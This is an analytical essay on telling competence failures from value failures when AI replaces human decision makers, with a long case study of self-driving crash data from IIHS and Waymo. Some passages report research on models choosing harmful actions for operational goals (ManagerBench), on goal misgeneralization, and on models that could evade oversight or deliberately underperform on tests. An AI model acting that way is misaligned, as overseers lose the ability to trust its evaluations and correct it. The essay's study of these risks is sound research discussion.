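# Separating competence failures from value failures when AI replaces human decision makers

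## What makes a harm a failure of competence or a failure of values

A decision can go wrong through a failure of competence or a failure of values. A competence failure comes from limited skill, as when the decision maker overlooks something, misjudges what will happen, or carries out the action badly. A value failure comes from the decision maker's aims. People have long distinguished the two in human decision makers, since a careless surgeon and a greedy one do different kinds of damage. The distinction has become important in practice as AI systems take over decisions about driving, bail, diagnosis, trading and what people read online. An AI system may be more skilled than the person it replaces, but its aims usually come from whoever deploys or uses it, and better sensors or a larger model will not change those aims.

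Suppose a bank's computer has to approve or refuse a card payment. It uses information about the amount, the shop, the time and the cardholder's past purchases to predict the chance that a thief is using the card, say 5 percent. The bank's aims determine how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad it would be to pay a thief. The system then has to execute its decision, which for a refusal means blocking the right payment before the money leaves. Weakness in the information, the prediction or the execution is a failure of competence. The aims are separate, and the cardholder's purchase history can't show what they should be.

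Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put this division into the notation of economics. A decision maker picks an action x, whose payoff u(x, θ) depends on an unknown state of the world θ (here, fraud or no fraud). Prediction uses a signal to refine the probabilities of the possible states, and "judgment" is their word for working out u. The best action is the one with the highest average payoff under the refined probabilities. A bank that knew a payment was fraudulent would refuse it, but a bank in doubt has to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. In their medical example, software gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, somebody must also judge how bad a needless biopsy would be and how bad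 a missed cancer would be.

Judgment in this sense is also partly a skill. A bank that wants profit may never have found out how many customers close their accounts after a wrongful refusal. Better knowledge would correct that, so a bad table of payoffs does not necessarily reflect bad values.

### Keep the aims, raise the skill

A competence failure is a harm that would disappear if the decision maker kept the same aims but perceived, predicted, planned or acted better. A value failure is a harm that would remain however skilled the decision maker became, because the decision maker's aims differ from the stated standard by which the harm is judged.

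Suppose the bank pays out on a stolen card because the pattern of theft is new to its software. Better software would have stopped the payment without any change in the bank's aims, so this is a competence failure. Now suppose the bank knows that a certain merchant swindles people but keeps approving the payments because it earns a fee on each one and the customers bear the loss. This is a value failure, because the bank already knows about the fraud and better detection would not change what it does.

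Whether the swindle counts as a failure depends on how one ranks the outcomes. It went well for a shareholder who cares only about fees, but it was a failure for the customers and under the law. The reference standard is the ranking of outcomes used to measure harm, and it might be based on the law, a patient's interest or total welfare.

Separating competence failures from value failures requires first stating the standard by which the system is judged. "Misalignment" usually means a gap between what an AI system does or pursues and what people intended, but as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Anyone free to choose among these after the damage can describe almost any harm as unintended. Großmann imagines an AI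 system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of that time, it did nothing wrong. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, a standard based purely on consequences would count the system as misaligned in hindsight. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by judging an act on what was knowable beforehand, and Großmann wants AI judged the same way. Harm alone doesn't show whether a system's aims were bad, since a well-aimed system can do harm by accident and a badly aimed one can go years without doing any.

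The standard need not rank every outcome. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that society has no complete ranking of outcomes, and they cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general procedure short of dictatorship can build one from individual preferences. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. By society's standard, a system then commits a value failure if it picks B when A is available, but not if A is unavailable and it picks B over C, even though some people strongly prefer C. Larger groups agree on fewer comparisons, so a standard based on what all of humanity agrees on settles far fewer cases than one based on what the people in a hospital agree on.

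In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using anyone's bare preferences as the standard, because preferences shift with context and people construct them from deeper reasons and values. They propose using norms that suit the system's social role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This suits many of the jobs that AI is taking over, because professions such as medicine already have written duties of this kind. The need to choose remains, though, since an insurer and a patient may disagree about what the role requires.

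### The threshold rule

For a large class of decisions, the aims come down to one number. Suppose a system estimates a probability p that a case is dangerous, and can either act (brake, block, order a biopsy) or leave the case alone. Acting on a harmless case is a false alarm, with cost c_FP, for "false positive". Leaving a dangerous case alone is a miss, with cost c_FN, for "false negative". Correct choices cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the case alone is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

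(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the estimated probability above which the system acts. It depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and one tenth if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form of the rule that allows correct decisions to carry costs or benefits too. Elkan stresses that it can be rational to act as if something were true when it is probably false, and a bank may be right to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest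 payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 23 percent, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4 percent.

The $20 for annoyance, however, measures the bank's loss. A traveller stranded at a hotel desk at midnight might put the harm at $200, which would raise the threshold for refusing the $1,000 payment from 4 percent to about 18 percent. The forecast of fraud is the same in both calculations. If it falls between 4 and 18 percent, the bank refuses a payment that the traveller's standard would allow.

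The rule assumes that p is accurate. A system that overestimates danger can flag exactly the same cases as one that gives heavy weight to misses, so telling them apart by their behaviour requires further assumptions.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 cases are dangerous. The reference standard treats a miss as equal to 10 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 percent. The operator, meaning the company or institution that deploys the system and sets its goals and limits, treats a miss as equal to 3.5 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/4.5, or about 22 percent. A human does the job now, and a more accurate detector is available. Both the human and the detector can use either weighting. The table gives the losses in units of one false alarm.

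| Who decides | Whose error costs | Misses | False alarms | Loss by the standard | Loss by the operator's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Operator's | 30 | 180 | 480 | 285 |
| Human | Standard's | 15 | 270 | 420 | 322.5 |
| Better detector | Operator's | 20 | 20 | 220 | 90 |
| Better detector | Standard's | 5 | 90 | 140 | 107.5 |

The human who applies the operator's costs misses 30 cases and raises 180 false alarms. The standard counts each miss as 10 and each false alarm as 1, so the loss is 480. Replacing the human with the better detector, while keeping the operator's costs, reduces the loss to 220, so competence accounts for 260. Switching the detector to the standard's costs makes it flag more cases and miss 5 instead of 20. This reduces the loss to 140, so values account for 80. The remaining 140 comes from errors the detector makes even with the standard's costs, and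 only more skill could remove it.

If the aims change first instead, the human who switches to the standard's costs misses 15 and raises 270 false alarms, for a loss of 420, so values account for 60. Replacing this human with the detector then reduces the loss from 420 to 140, so competence accounts for 280. The total improvement is 340 in either order, but the split between values and competence differs.

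This is because skill and aims increase each other's effects. To catch 15 additional dangerous cases, the human has to raise 90 extra false alarms, or six per catch. The better detector makes the same 15 catches with 70 extra false alarms, or fewer than five per catch. The difference of 20 comes from both changes together. Averaging the results from the two orders would attribute 270 to competence and 70 to values, but this is a convention, and nothing about the 1,000 cases makes it better than another split.

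The question at hand can settle the order. Someone who wants to know what adopting the AI will do by itself should change the detector first, since an operator that buys new software normally keeps its old priorities. A regulator who can impose new error costs this year, before any detector arrives, should look at the figure of 60.

The last column shows why the operator will not fix the problem unprompted. Resetting the detector to match the standard's weights would raise the operator's loss, measured by its own weights, from 90 to 107.5. Each extra catch brings between four and five more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a catch is worth 10 false alarms but not if it is worth 3.5. The table also shows that values account for a larger share of the remaining harm once the detector is in place. Correcting the aims would remove 60 of 480, an eighth of the harm, with the human in charge,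 and 80 of 220, more than a third, with the detector.

"However skilled" is best read as "as skilled as the available information allows". Read literally, it would make the 80 a competence failure, because a perfect detector would make no mistakes whichever way the errors were weighted. But even the most skilled decision maker is left with some doubt. No driver, human or machine, can be certain that nobody is about to step out from behind a parked van. Wherever real doubt remains, a disagreement about how bad each kind of error is remains a value failure. The case of the bank and its swindling merchant doesn't need this refinement, because the harm there would be the same even with certainty.

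### Trying to do what someone wants

The best-known version of the distinction in AI research comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants ..." Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or not know everything H cares about. Christiano writes that teaching the assistant more would make the assistant better but not more aligned, because alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability.

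On Christiano's account, a mistake about what H wants is a failure of competence. Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, since A was trying to do what H wanted. Even moral mistakes are failures of competence, provided the motive is right. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this idea "intent alignment", a narrower and more helpful name, since people use "alignment" to mean many other things.

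Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". The meaning of "trying" is unclear for a machine, and the meaning of "what H wants" is even less clear. Asking whether a system is trying to help may make no sense for very weak systems, such as a program that reads handwritten digits.

Readers of the post compared a motivation-competence split, which is how they understood Christiano, with a definition-optimization split. In a definition-optimization split, researchers first define the behaviour they want from an AI and then work out how to obtain it. In a motivation-competence split, they build an AI that is trying to help and then make it good at helping. Supporters of the motivation-competence split observed that people already manage the motivation half, and that it is easy to picture a person who sincerely wants to help but impossible to write out a full definition of what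 one wants. They also expected errors to do less damage under this split, because a slightly clumsy helper causes small problems, while a powerful optimizer with a slightly wrong definition may produce a terrible outcome.

Critics replied that the motivation-competence split makes some urgent problems sound minor by classifying them as competence failures. For example, an AI that is sincerely trying to help might give people power faster than they mature morally, or persuade them with arguments that are compelling but wrong. Defenders granted that a definition should not determine which problems take priority.

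The harder objection was that some failures seem to involve both competence and values. In one example, a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person is connected to an extremely capable question-answering machine. The imitation asks a careless question, and to answer it the machine starts doing something destructive. One side called this clearly a competence failure, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. The other side answered that once the machine started its destructive work, the combined system was no longer trying to do what anyone wanted. The discussion ended near a compromise, which was that a system made of several parts may be well motivated in some situations and not in others, and an incoherent one may have no single motive to assess. This limits the method, because the aims can be held fixed only if the decision maker has stable aims.

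People who test AI agents still have to distinguish failures of competence from failures of values. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf and sometimes do damage after a harmless request. It examines the agent's written reasoning to decide whether the agent intended the harmful act or slipped while pursuing a benign goal. The stated purpose is to find problems that better capabilities alone would not fix, which applies the same thought experiment. The method depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting what drove the agent.

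*ManagerBench* (2025) found that many language models choose harmful actions to reach an operational goal, and tested whether they fail to recognize the harm. Models and people rated pairs of options on a seven-point scale, where 1 means that the option serving the goal is much more harmful than the other and 4 is neutral. People averaged 2.14. The models ranged from 1.07 to 2.99, so they also rated the option serving the goal as more harmful, and the paper attributes their harmful choices to their priorities. The inference is reasonable, though recognizing a harm when asked about it is easier than noticing it in the middle of a task.

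A purely statistical test only partly separates failures of competence from failures of values. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which does not. In the models it measured, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Variance does suggest a lack of skill, but bias can come from either a lack of skill or bad aims. For example, a camera that always misses pedestrians at dusk is biased even if its owner's aims are good.

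### Whose aims?

Korinek and Balwit point out that under Christiano's definition, an AI counts as aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even when that hurts other people. They therefore separate direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

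Korinek and Balwit say direct alignment can fail at three points: working out what the operator wants, conveying it to the machine, and turning it into action. In one of their examples, Tim tells a phone assistant to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., and the call wakes his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. This is clearly a competence failure. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. If Mark is dismayed, Korinek and Balwit diagnose a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he chose was too narrow for what he wanted. If he learns of the polarization and carries on, they diagnose a failure of social alignment. The two versions differ only in Mark's attitude, since the software and its effects are the same in both.

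Their example of Ted shows that one also has to name the decision maker. Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its choices are biased. Ted had good aims but lacked skill, so for him this is a competence failure. But if the software's training target was to match past hiring decisions, greater skill at that target would reproduce the old bias more faithfully. The same harm is then a value failure of the software and a competence failure of Ted. Both labels can be correct because the thought experiment raises the software's skill in one case and Ted's in the other.

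Some schemes for sorting AI risks leave the operator's own aims out. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas:

- misuse, where a user causes harm against the developer's intent
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly does so
- mistakes, where the AI does not realize it is causing harm
- structural risks, which arise from many parties together and which no change to a single person or system would have prevented

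"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" lists better capabilities as one remedy for mistakes, much as the definition of a competence failure would suggest. But it defines misuse, misalignment and mistakes all relative to what the developer intended. A harm that the developer foresaw and accepted for the sake of revenue is none of the three, and it is not clearly structural either. The paper says that its risk areas overlap and are not exhaustive, but the case they miss is the usual one when a business automates a decision.

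Better alignment with the operator or user can also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do so for people who want terrible things. They add that some approaches could in principle avoid this trade-off.

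All of this assumes that the aims behind a harm belong to somebody in particular. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) doubts that they always do. She imagines Bob, who is considering an AI system for planning business strategy that will determine whether his firm thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if such systems spread, they will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. Eventually the systems use all the resources of the universe to keep many 21st-century businesses prosperous. This could be called misuse, because Bob chose it knowingly, misalignment, because the strange goals that prevailed were the machines' own, or an accident on the part of the legislators who left the choice to Bob. Grace argues that the outcome required both Bob's indifference to the distant future and the machines' odd goals, and that this is a natural way for things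 to go wrong in an economy.

The thought experiment can classify the harm in Bob's case, but it cannot divide the blame between Bob and the machines. Bob foresaw the result, so more foresight would not have helped, and the harm is a value failure by any standard that counts future people. But correcting either Bob's aims or the machines' aims would have prevented the disaster, so whichever correction is made first gets all the credit. This is the order problem of the 1,000 cases in its most extreme form.

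### Aims that nobody chose

The goals of Bob's machines have a different origin from the bank's desire for fees. An AI has an inherited preference when its settings, instructions, training data or training target pass on a preference that its operator or user already held. Training can also instil aims that nobody held or chose, which are a third source of harm alongside lack of skill and inherited preferences.

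*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. In a specification failure, people state the goal badly, often by training the system on a proxy, a measurable quantity such as clicks or spending that stands in for what they want. In a generalization failure, they state the goal correctly, but the system learns a different one that happened to fit the training examples. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, and Großmann describes it as a model behaving competently in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. Christiano gives a reason to expect such failures, which is that the objective that shaped a system need not be the system's own motive. For example, evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be a mistake to conclude that people want fitness.

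A simple version of this is common in ordinary software. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy and so behave as if the threshold were one half. A developer who never considers how bad each kind of error is has therefore built a system that treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, even if nobody at the company believes they are. In the invented example, where the standard calls for action at 9 percent, such a system would ignore a case with a 40 percent chance of danger.

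By the definitions above, an aim of this kind produces value failures, because making the system more skilled does not change the aim. More skill may also increase the harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence, and argue that fixing one can make the other worse. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up helps people who rely on its answers, but if the model also comes to understand its own situation better, and it has bad aims, it could use that understanding to evade oversight or deliberately underperform on tests.

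The remedies also differ. An operator knows the priorities it has set, and a customer, a court or a regulator can press it to change them. An aim that arose in training, as researchers have observed in chatbots, may be unknown to the operator. The operator would often be glad to remove it, but needs better methods of training and inspection to do so. For the developer, the harm is therefore a failure of competence at building the system, even though it came from the system's aims.

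## Which car crashes better perception would prevent

Investigators have recorded the causes of thousands of road crashes in detail, so driving is a good test of the distinction between competence and value failures. In 94 percent of US crashes, the last failure in the chain of events is a driver's error. This implies that self-driving cars would prevent most crashes, as many people have assumed, only if the cars avoid every kind of driver error, including the kind that comes from wanting to arrive sooner. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) estimates how many crashes would remain if automated cars perceived better than people but otherwise made the same mistakes. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization that car insurers fund.

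The data came from a federal survey of crash causes covering 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, each crash happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an emergency medical crew and left at least one vehicle needing a tow. The survey therefore leaves out minor collisions and crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and sleepy drivers are probably more common.

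The researchers sorted what the drivers did wrong into five categories, which IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) illustrates with examples:

- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, a blocked view or noticing a hazard too late
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap in traffic or what another road user is about to do
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions, driving aggressively or following too closely
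- execution and performance, such as a botched evasive manoeuvre or overcorrecting
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, with perfect sensors and systems that never broke down. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent every crash with an incapacitated driver (10 percent of the total) and every crash in which the only driver factors were perceptual (23 percent). That would prevent 33 percent of crashes and leave 67 percent. Planning and deciding factors contributed to 41 percent of all crashes, execution to 23 percent and prediction to 17 percent.

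This is a partial version of the thought experiment that defines a competence failure. It improves perception and keeps the driver awake and sober, but it doesn't change the driver's aims or other skills. The 67 percent therefore combines whatever those aims and skills contribute.

### How one crash gets several causes

The shares for planning, execution and prediction add up to 81 percent, more than the 67 percent of crashes that remain, because many crashes have more than one cause. IIHS's *Status Report* (2020) divides the 67 percent into 61 percent with poor decisions and other driver errors, 4 percent with unknown causes and 2 percent with vehicle failures. If the 61 percent covers all three categories, their shares exceed it by 20 points, so between 10 and 20 percent of all crashes had factors from at least two categories. The figure is 20 percent if no crash had factors from all three,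 and 10 percent if every overlapping crash did.

Mueller's slides reproduce one of the case files. On a rainy weekday morning, a 39-year-old woman was driving a 1993 Toyota Camry down a curving rural road at close to the 40 mph limit. The car hit standing water a quarter of an inch deep, lost its grip and spun across the oncoming lane into a utility pole, seriously injuring her. The investigators recorded worn tyres as the "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the final event in the chain, because the rear tyres had no tread left. They listed the wet road and "traveling too fast for conditions (reasons unknown)" as associated factors.

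This crash had a vehicle factor, a road factor and a driver factor, and it might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. The speed is a planning factor, but a car with perfect perception would have detected the water, and if it also knew the state of its tyres, it could have slowed down without its owner caring more about safety. Mueller and colleagues counted a crash as preventable by better perception only if no other kind of driver error played a part. Their estimate of 33 percent may therefore be too low for perfect sensors, though perfect sensors are a generous assumption.

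### How much of the remainder comes from values

The remaining two thirds of crashes are not all value failures, although IIHS's announcement of the study can be read that way. IIHS said that to avoid those crashes, automated cars would have to be "specifically programmed to prioritize safety over speed and convenience". But a driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming truck, or who jerks the wheel too far while swerving, was trying to avoid a crash and lacked the skill. Planning factors appear in only 41 percent of crashes, so the remaining two thirds include another 26 percent of all crashes that involve no planning factor. These consist of errors of prediction and execution, vehicle failures and unknown causes.

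Automated cars can lack these skills too. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, after failures of perception, prediction and execution. IIHS recounts that the system at first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre.

The remaining candidate for value failures is the planning group. Speeding contributed to 23 percent of all crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15 percent, while following too closely and other aggressive driving contributed to 3 percent each. Mueller and colleagues write that factors such as speeding and disobeying traffic laws "reflect driver preferences". That must often be true, since most people who run a red light to save a minute know that it is dangerous, and seeing better would not stop them.

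But a driver can also speed because they misjudge the risk. The investigators never managed to interview the driver of the Camry, who was still receiving treatment, so nobody knows why she took the bend at that speed. Suppose the true chance of a spin was 1 in 1,000, and she would have slowed down for any chance above 1 in 10,000. If she drove on because she put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the crash was a competence failure, and a warning about her tyres would have prevented it. Suppose instead that she knew the true chance but was in such a hurry that she would have slowed only for a chance above 1 in 100. Then the warning would have changed nothing, and by any standard that calls for slowing at 1 in 1,000, the crash was a value failure, even though the case file would be the same.

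Whether a crash counts as a failure also depends on the reference standard. Mueller and colleagues ask what would maximize safety, so by their standard any avoidable crash is a failure. Under a standard based on total welfare, the time people save by driving faster would also count, and some crashes would be the result of risks worth taking. Under a standard based on posted speed limits, the Camry's driver would not be at fault.

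Values also play a part in the third of crashes that better perception is supposed to prevent. Distraction is a perceptual error, but a driver who reads a text message at 50 mph has usually chosen to. Many incapacitated drivers chose to drink and then to drive. A self-driving car prevents these crashes without improving anyone's priorities, because the passenger can read messages or sleep off the drink while the car monitors the road. As in the case of Bob and his machines, either better perception or better priorities would have prevented the harm.

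### The industry's answer of 72 percent

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, objected on the day IIHS announced the study. In PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), the coalition argued that companies can program automated cars to "never speed or break traffic laws", which would remove another 38 percent of crashes. Adding this to the crashes that better perception and sobriety would prevent gave a total of 72 percent. (PAVE started from 34 percent rather than 33. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* reported that the version released in June 2020 put perception-only crashes at 24 percent, a point higher than the version in the journal that December.)

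The 38 percent is the sum of speeding and illegal manoeuvres, so it may count some crashes twice. It also assumes that obeying the law would have prevented every crash in which a violation played a part. Mueller and colleagues were much stricter with perception, crediting it only when perception errors were the only kind of driver error. But PAVE gave no credit for better prediction or execution, even though, according to Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, it believed that automated cars have "a huge advantage" in execution.

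IIHS and PAVE agreed on what had caused the crashes but disagreed on what designers would choose. IIHS's forecast that 33 percent of crashes would be prevented assumes that cars take the same risks as people, while PAVE's forecast of 72 percent assumes that they obey the law. Based on IIHS's own data, the 38-point gap is roughly the most that this choice could account for with perception held fixed. Bellon (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*, also attributed the 72 percent to "design choices".

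PAVE was confident that developers would not trade safety for a rider's preferences. Automotive Fleet quotes its blog post as saying that such a trade might make sense in science fiction, but that "no AV developer has even hinted that this would be an option". If automated cars ever broke traffic rules, PAVE expected them to do it for safety. IIHS worried that the cars would inherit a preference for speed from riders who like to arrive quickly. That worry looks less far-fetched now that Tesla lets owners choose among speed profiles and Waymo has made its robotaxis drive more assertively.

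Obeying the law would not always be enough either, since the Camry's driver was going close to the speed limit. Mueller calls obeying the law "a starting point" and adds that automated cars must also drive defensively and adapt to conditions. IIHS gives the example of driving more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. How much more slowly again depends on priorities.

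Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, disputed the study on engineering grounds in *IIHS is wrong in claim that only 1/3rd of crashes can be prevented* (2020). He expected planning and execution errors to be the easiest to fix, because developers can rehearse dangerous situations millions of times in simulation. He thought prediction would be the hardest part, since people are good at guessing what other people will do. He also argued that the final crash rate would be "a safety officer's decision", because developers keep removing errors until the car seems safe enough and then release it. On this account, a crash caused by poor prediction is a competence failure of the car, but it also depends partly on the values of the company that chose to release a car with that level of skill.

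### Waymo's record

In 2020 nobody could check these forecasts against a large driverless fleet. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, now operates one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas.

Most of the work was finding comparable crashes, because federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues started with 977 separate incidents involving automated vehicles from several companies. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no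 expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. For human drivers, they used police records and federal mileage estimates, leaving out freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
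|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure rests on two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little across the other three cities, and most of the difference in the last column comes from variation in the human rate. Some of that variation may come from reporting rules. Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so the Phoenix figures may include more minor human crashes. The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have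 had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

This 68 percent can't be compared directly with the forecasts of 33 and 72 percent, so it doesn't show that PAVE was right. The forecasts were about serious crashes across the whole country if every vehicle were automated, whereas Waymo drives on city streets among people who run into it. Its car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10. Even so, a reduction this large makes it hard to believe that Waymo's cars differ from human drivers only in seeing better. They must also predict better, handle the car better or take fewer risks.

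The types of crash give some hints about which crashes better perception would prevent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Constant attention would produce both results, but so would long following distances and low speeds. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, although a car that brakes early and often might be expected to get hit more. These figures come from small counts, however. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, and the uncertainty around the 40 percent figure is wide enough to include no difference.

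The comparison has other limits. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and three researchers had to settle their disagreements by discussion. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones, and there are no mileage data to adjust for this. Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, but 31 of its 64 cars were empty at the time, which left fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California still carry no passenger. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period, but the human rate is only about one per 50 million miles.

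The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, who account for some of Waymo's advantage over the average driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benchmark measures how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive. Both comparisons are legitimate, but comparing Waymo with how well a person could drive is closer to a test of skill.

Waymo's own figures now cover far more driving. In September 2026 Waymo reported on more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It calculated 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The reduction in injury crashes amounts to 841, which implies that Waymo had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. These are Waymo's calculations, but IIHS independently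 found a very similar reduction of 81 percent. The additional miles also make rarer crashes easier to measure. IIHS had data on only three crashes with cyclists and could not tell whether Waymo did better or worse than people. Waymo now reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

### Skill and caution can produce the same crash rate

A car can avoid a collision by reacting faster or by having driven more slowly in the first place. The distance it needs to stop is

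d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take hold and a is the rate at which it slows. The first term is the distance it covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

A person driving at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres before the car begins to slow. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 13 metres, for a total of 33. A machine that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops from the same speed in just under 20 metres. The person could also stop within that distance, without reacting any faster, by driving at 20 mph. If a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead, the person driving at 30 mph hits the child, while the machine at 30 mph and the person at 20 mph both stop in time.

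A crash record would show the machine and the slow driver as equally safe, but not that the slow driver takes three minutes to cover each mile instead of two. To separate skill from caution, one would need to compare the speeds, following distances and journey times behind Waymo's figures with those of human drivers on the same streets.

There is evidence that automated cars drive cautiously. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025), which looks for rules that distinguish automated from human-driven vehicles by how they move, found that automated ones slowed about three times as much before changing lanes and did not rush at signals. This caution may reflect a deliberate preference for safety, but it may also compensate for weak prediction, since a car that cannot predict whether a cyclist will turn is safer hanging back.

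A car can also pass safety tests through caution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe through simulated tests of 14 driving abilities at the University of Michigan. They recorded collisions separately from driving style, which they graded from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The system passed six tests, mostly by driving conservatively. For example, it overreacted to 81 percent of the vehicles that cut in front of it, and in 71 percent of the crosswalk cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. It failed the other eight tests, and in a simulation of ordinary traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Caution had made up for its lack of skill in some situations but not in others, so judging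 it only by collisions in the six tests it passed would have overstated its ability. Waymo's low crash rate over 270 million miles of real traffic must therefore reflect considerable skill, but we can't tell from this how much of its advantage over human drivers comes from skill.

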